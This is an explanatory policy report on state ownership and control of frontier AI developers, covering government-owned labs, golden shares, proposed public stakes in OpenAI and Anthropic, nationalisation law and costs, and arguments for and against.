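Governments already own several organisations that train AI models or could do so. In 2026, none of them had a model as good as the best American ones. They differ considerably in who can give them orders and what those orders can cover.

#### Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon family of models. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, which the Abu Dhabi government set up in 2020. Because the institute has no private shareholders to object, the government can direct it much as it directs a department. The government does not publish its instructions, so outsiders know little about how often it intervenes.

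One limit on Abu Dhabi's control is the institute's own policy of releasing model weights. It has made the weights of many Falcon models available for anyone to download, and no government order could bring those copies back. An order to stop training would affect only future models.

#### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and Arabic-language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025. He chairs both the company and the fund and is also prime minister, so he would have little need to issue the company a formal direction. There is no public record of him halting a model or delaying one for safety tests.

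The US government also has some power over Humain, because the company's data centres depend on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The US could slow Humain down by refusing the next licence, even if the crown prince objected.

#### The US national laboratories

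The US Department of Energy owns 16 of its 17 national laboratories but pays contractors to run them. For example, a company led by the Battelle research organisation and the University of Tennessee runs Oak Ridge, which has one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The staff work for the contractor, which can pay them more than the civil service would.

The department gives its orders through the contract. It can add its own safety and security rules, which the contractor must follow. A standard clause in many US government contracts lets an official stop all or part of the work for 90 days by written order. This power is almost the same as the specific test order, and the official does not have to find any danger first. The laboratories' contracts also let the department stop work that breaches safety rules.

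The best-known halt came in July 2004, when Los Alamos could not find two disks thought to hold nuclear secrets. The laboratory's director suspended nearly all its work, and a week later the Energy Secretary stopped classified work with removable disks at sites across the country. Some work at Los Alamos did not restart for months, and one official estimate put the cost at $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. The government could stop a dangerous project at one of its laboratories quickly, but it could also stop much harmless work by mistake.

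#### Britain's research agency ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. Parliament wanted it to take risks without ministers choosing its projects. The 2022 Act that created it therefore lets ministers direct it only for reasons of national security. It has no equivalent of the coal Act's power to direct a board in the national interest.

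A minister could use this power to stop ARIA funding a model that might help a hostile state, but could not block funding merely because a model was expensive or embarrassing. Ministers also appoint ARIA's chair and provide its money, so they can influence it without issuing a direction. No direction to ARIA is publicly known.

### Golden shares and small stakes

A government can also gain a little influence over a company without buying it. One way is to hold a golden share, which is a small or nominal holding with special rights. Japan's Nippon Steel needed President Trump's approval to buy US Steel, and he gave it in June 2025 in return for a US government golden share in the company.

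US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, change its name, cut its promised investment or shift production abroad. The share also restricts the company's ability to close or idle plants. Within three months, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned US Steel that Trump would use his rights to block its plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. US Steel reversed its decision, so the government did not have to formally use those rights.

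A similar share in an AI developer could require the government's consent before the developer released a model above a certain level of capability or copied model weights abroad. The government would probably find such a share hard to get. Trump had something to trade because a foreign buyer needed his approval, but a developer that was not selling itself would not have that reason to agree.

A much larger holding can still bring little influence, as the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it money that Intel was already due to receive in grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. However, it can buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which gives Intel a financial reason to keep that majority.

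#### Five per cent of OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). The report described early talks about a broader arrangement in which Anthropic, Google and Meta might give up similar stakes and a government fund would hold them all. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

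The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion in March 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. But it would not let the government direct OpenAI, because the nonprofit would still appoint the whole board. The plan would give the public a financial interest in the company, and might make officials friendlier to it.

Trump called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing", but his officials disagreed about what to do with them, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured investment accounts for children and Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, neither of which is mainly a way to control the developers.

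Foreign governments already have a financial interest in AI developers. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* reports that Singapore's state fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, and that its holding was worth about $15 billion when the shares were first sold. That is roughly 1 per cent of the company. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* describes similar investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI by MGX, a firm that Abu Dhabi launched. Nothing suggests that either investor can tell a developer how to test its models.

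#### Senator Sanders's half

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would go much further. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) summarises the bill. Any company whose annual AI sales reached $200 million would owe a one-off tax of half its stock, paid in shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the shares and use their voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public.

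Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes him as saying that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". A 50% stake worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the estimate is presumably based on the full value of firms such as Google's parent, Alphabet.

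The bill's two aims could conflict. The payments to the public would take 5 per cent of the fund each year. If the companies paid small dividends or none, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash, and would lose votes each year as a result. Its 50 per cent stake would shrink to 47.5 per cent after one year.

Half the stock might also give the government less control than Sanders wants. In Anthropic, it would carry about a quarter of the general votes if the founders kept their special share. Before the bill appeared, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would receive equal board representation at each company. Equal representation would mean overriding the companies' charters.

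The developers would probably argue that making them hand over half their stock amounts to a seizure of property. They could cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the government had to pay farmers when it made them hand over part of their raisin crop. Sanders could reply that a tax does not normally require compensation. The argument may never reach a court, because TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. TAG24 also notes that Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 per cent.

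### How a nationalisation would work

#### In the United States

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, and property includes company shares. But Youngstown suggests that the president would need authority from Congress to take over a company.

Congress would therefore pass an Act that named or described the companies it covered. The Act would transfer their shares to the government and provide the money to pay for them. Shareholders could challenge the takeover, but if a court found it lawful, the remaining dispute would be over the price. The price is normally what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking, excluding any rise or fall in value caused by the government's own plans.

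The US government's largest recent takeovers have been rescues. In September 2008 it lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and received almost 80 per cent of the company. A shareholder sued. The trial judge found that the government had no right to demand the shares, but he awarded no money because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worth nothing. An appeals court later dismissed the claim on other grounds.

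A rescue is probably also the most likely way for a government to acquire a majority stake in an AI developer. These companies need enormous amounts of money for computers. If investors stopped supplying it, a government that did not want the company to fail could provide the money in exchange for shares, at a time when the price was low and the owners were unable to refuse.

#### In Britain

Britain would also need an Act to nationalise an AI developer, as it did for British Steel. Such Acts usually let a minister transfer the shares by order, and the government then pays the price set by an independent valuer, sometimes in bonds. Shareholders can challenge the valuation in court.

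Parliament has more freedom than Congress to decide how much compensation to pay when it nationalises a company. When Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, it based compensation on share values from a period that ended in February 1974. Some of the companies had grown since then, and inflation had been high. The owners complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in 1986. The court held that a state nationalising an industry may choose its own method of valuation unless the choice is manifestly unreasonable.

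It is unclear whether Britain has anything to nationalise. Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate, but it belongs to Alphabet. If the government took over the British company that employs the staff, other parts of the group might still own the model weights, patents and computers.

### What 51 per cent of OpenAI would cost

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its value depends on what investors pay when it raises money. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buyers often pay more than the market price for control of a company, so the table shows the effect of adding 30 per cent.

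| Share of OpenAI | At $852 billion (March 2026) | At $1.4 trillion (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $42.6 billion | $70 billion |
| 51 per cent | $434.5 billion | $714 billion |
| 51 per cent, plus a 30 per cent premium | $564.9 billion | $928.2 billion |

Waiting from March to September would have raised the price of a bare majority of OpenAI by about $280 billion. At the September value, that majority would have cost about a tenth of what the US federal government spent in 2025. The government would own an asset in return, but taxpayers would lose the same $280 billion if OpenAI's value fell back to its March level.

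Under the British approach to compensation, an Act passed in September could have fixed the price at the March value. Shareholders would then have received 39 per cent less than the September value, which American shareholders could insist on.

And for all this money, the government would still not control OpenAI unless it also took the nonprofit's right to appoint the board.

### Taking only the shares that control Anthropic

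Porcaro suggests that instead of buying Anthropic, the government could seize its Class T and Class F shares, which control the company but have no claim on its value. He thinks the government would have to pay some compensation, but possibly far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then hoping for.

American courts generally base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. This helps his argument, because the trustees have no financial interest in the company and the founders would keep their ordinary shares. The founders could reply that control is worth a great deal even if it pays no dividend, since anyone who wanted to buy the company would have to persuade them. No court has had to value a share quite like this.

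Ordinary investors would probably sue too, because the market price might fall sharply. Porcaro thinks their claim could be surprisingly weak, because they would still own their shares and Anthropic warned in its filing that the trust might act against their financial interests. But a court might distrust the manoeuvre, since the government would get control of a huge company for a fraction of its value.

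Even then, the government's control would have limits. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit rules if someone who did not share the company's mission acquired the Class T share. The researchers could also leave, as they could after any takeover.

### The case for public ownership

In The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argue that governments should nationalise parts of the AI industry. Their first reason is safety, because a very capable model might help someone attack a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. States control nuclear technology because it can destroy cities as well as power them, and Baig and Annett think states should control the most dangerous AI for the same reason.

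The newspaper replies that uranium is a physical substance that guards can fence off, whereas AI is software and knowledge that has already spread around the world. This is a good objection to nationalising AI in general, but a weaker one to nationalising the few companies at the frontier, because training their models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. The newspaper accepts that the argument for nationalisation is strongest for these companies.

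A better objection is that a government can own a company without paying attention to it. The British state owned the Post Office throughout the years when the company prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. Ministers had all the powers of an owner, but for a long time they treated the managers' complaints as a matter for the company. A nationalised AI developer would be safer only if the minister responsible wanted to know about its problems.

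Baig and Annett also worry that if whole economies come to depend on models from a handful of firms, the people who run those firms may gain political influence that nobody voted for. Public ownership would transfer that influence to a government that already has an army and a police force. Whether that is worse depends heavily on how well courts, elections and the press can restrain the government.

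Their last argument is that the public deserves a return, because public funds paid for much of the early research and the models were trained on text that millions of people wrote. This is a reason to share the profits, which a government can do through taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, has proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs. One advantage of a stake over a tax on profits is that it can gain value even while the company reports losses.

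### The case against

A government with shares in a developer has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. If the government held 5 per cent of OpenAI and the company were worth $1.4 trillion, a safety order that cut that value by a tenth would reduce the value of the government's stake by $7 billion. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that one government could end up as a developer's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority. A small public stake could then work as "political insurance" for the company.

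He favours small stakes anyway, with safeguards. An independent fund would hold the shares, its votes would be capped or suspended, and the company would get no special treatment under competition, liability or safety law. These safeguards would deal with much of the conflict, but they would also stop the government from using its stake to control the company. It would still need a law to make a developer test its models.

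Critics also expect a state-owned developer to lose its best people and fall behind. Researchers can earn far more from private companies than any civil service pays, and government departments tend to reward caution more than experiment. The national laboratories are a partial counterexample, because their contractors can set higher salaries and have sustained difficult research for decades. But the laboratories did not have to compete for staff with companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

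Slowing one developer would help address the concern that AI is advancing too fast only if its rivals slowed down as well. If the United States nationalised only one AI company, the staff could leave for a rival, and if it nationalised all of them, Chinese developers would still be competing.

The objection to state ownership that is hardest to answer is that a government could use the leading developer for political ends, such as watching its opponents or having the models praise the president. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, the company refused and later sued. If the state had owned the company, the government could have replaced anyone who refused, and nobody would have had the standing or the money to sue.

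Supporters of public ownership can answer that Parliament or Congress could write limits into the Act, such as a ban on directing what a model says about politics. ARIA shows that a legislature can deny ministers most of an owner's power. But a later legislature can repeal the limits, which would protect people only if someone outside government could enforce them.

### Control without purchase

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the US government would eventually bring frontier AI research into a single state project, like the Manhattan Project. Other researchers think "soft nationalization" is more likely, in which the government adds one form of control after another and buys the companies only as a last resort.

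A government might begin by requiring reports on training runs and stationing officials inside the companies. Later it could require its approval for customers, large training runs or senior appointments. Each step is cheaper than buying shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and none requires officials to separate Google's AI laboratory from the rest of Google. Kalash takes a similar view and thinks nationalisation in this sense has already begun, through subsidies, export controls and public contracts as well as equity stakes.

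The events of 2026 support them up to a point. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline without owning any shares in the company, and then obtained promises about testing. But calling this "nationalization" obscures the fact that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, lose the contracts and keep selling to everyone else, which a state-owned company could not have done.

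Soft control can also produce conflicting demands. In the same year, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions from Claude and the Commerce Department wanted it to strengthen them. A government that owned the company would have had to choose between the two, but one that acts through several departments and half a dozen statutes can leave the company to work out which demand matters more.

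### The two test orders

The table assumes that the government has no other power over the developer.

| Developer | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| British company, wholly state-owned, with the model articles | Allowed, by writing it into the articles | Allowed, by special resolution |
| Delaware company, wholly state-owned, with one class of shares | Only by appointing directors who agree | Only by appointing directors who agree |
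| Contractor-run US laboratory | Allowed, through the contract | Allowed, through the contract |
| British agency with ARIA's statute | Allowed only for national security | Allowed only for national security |
| Private developer with a passive 5 per cent state stake | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Private developer with no state stake | Not allowed | Not allowed |

State ownership makes the most difference to the general test order. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach of the order, but a government that owns the developer can act without proving one. It can ask for the test results every week, tie the chief executive's bonus to them and replace a board that keeps rushing.

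State ownership would mainly save time and argument in giving the test order. If the government owned the company, a minister would not need to show that the model was dangerous, and no private shareholder could claim compensation for the delay. The government would bear the whole loss, which might make it slower to give the order. A good statute could achieve the same halt at a private developer without the government buying the company.

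A statute could also apply to every developer in the country, whereas an order the government gives as an owner binds only the company it owns. If the government halted its own model for 90 days, private competitors could use the time to catch up.
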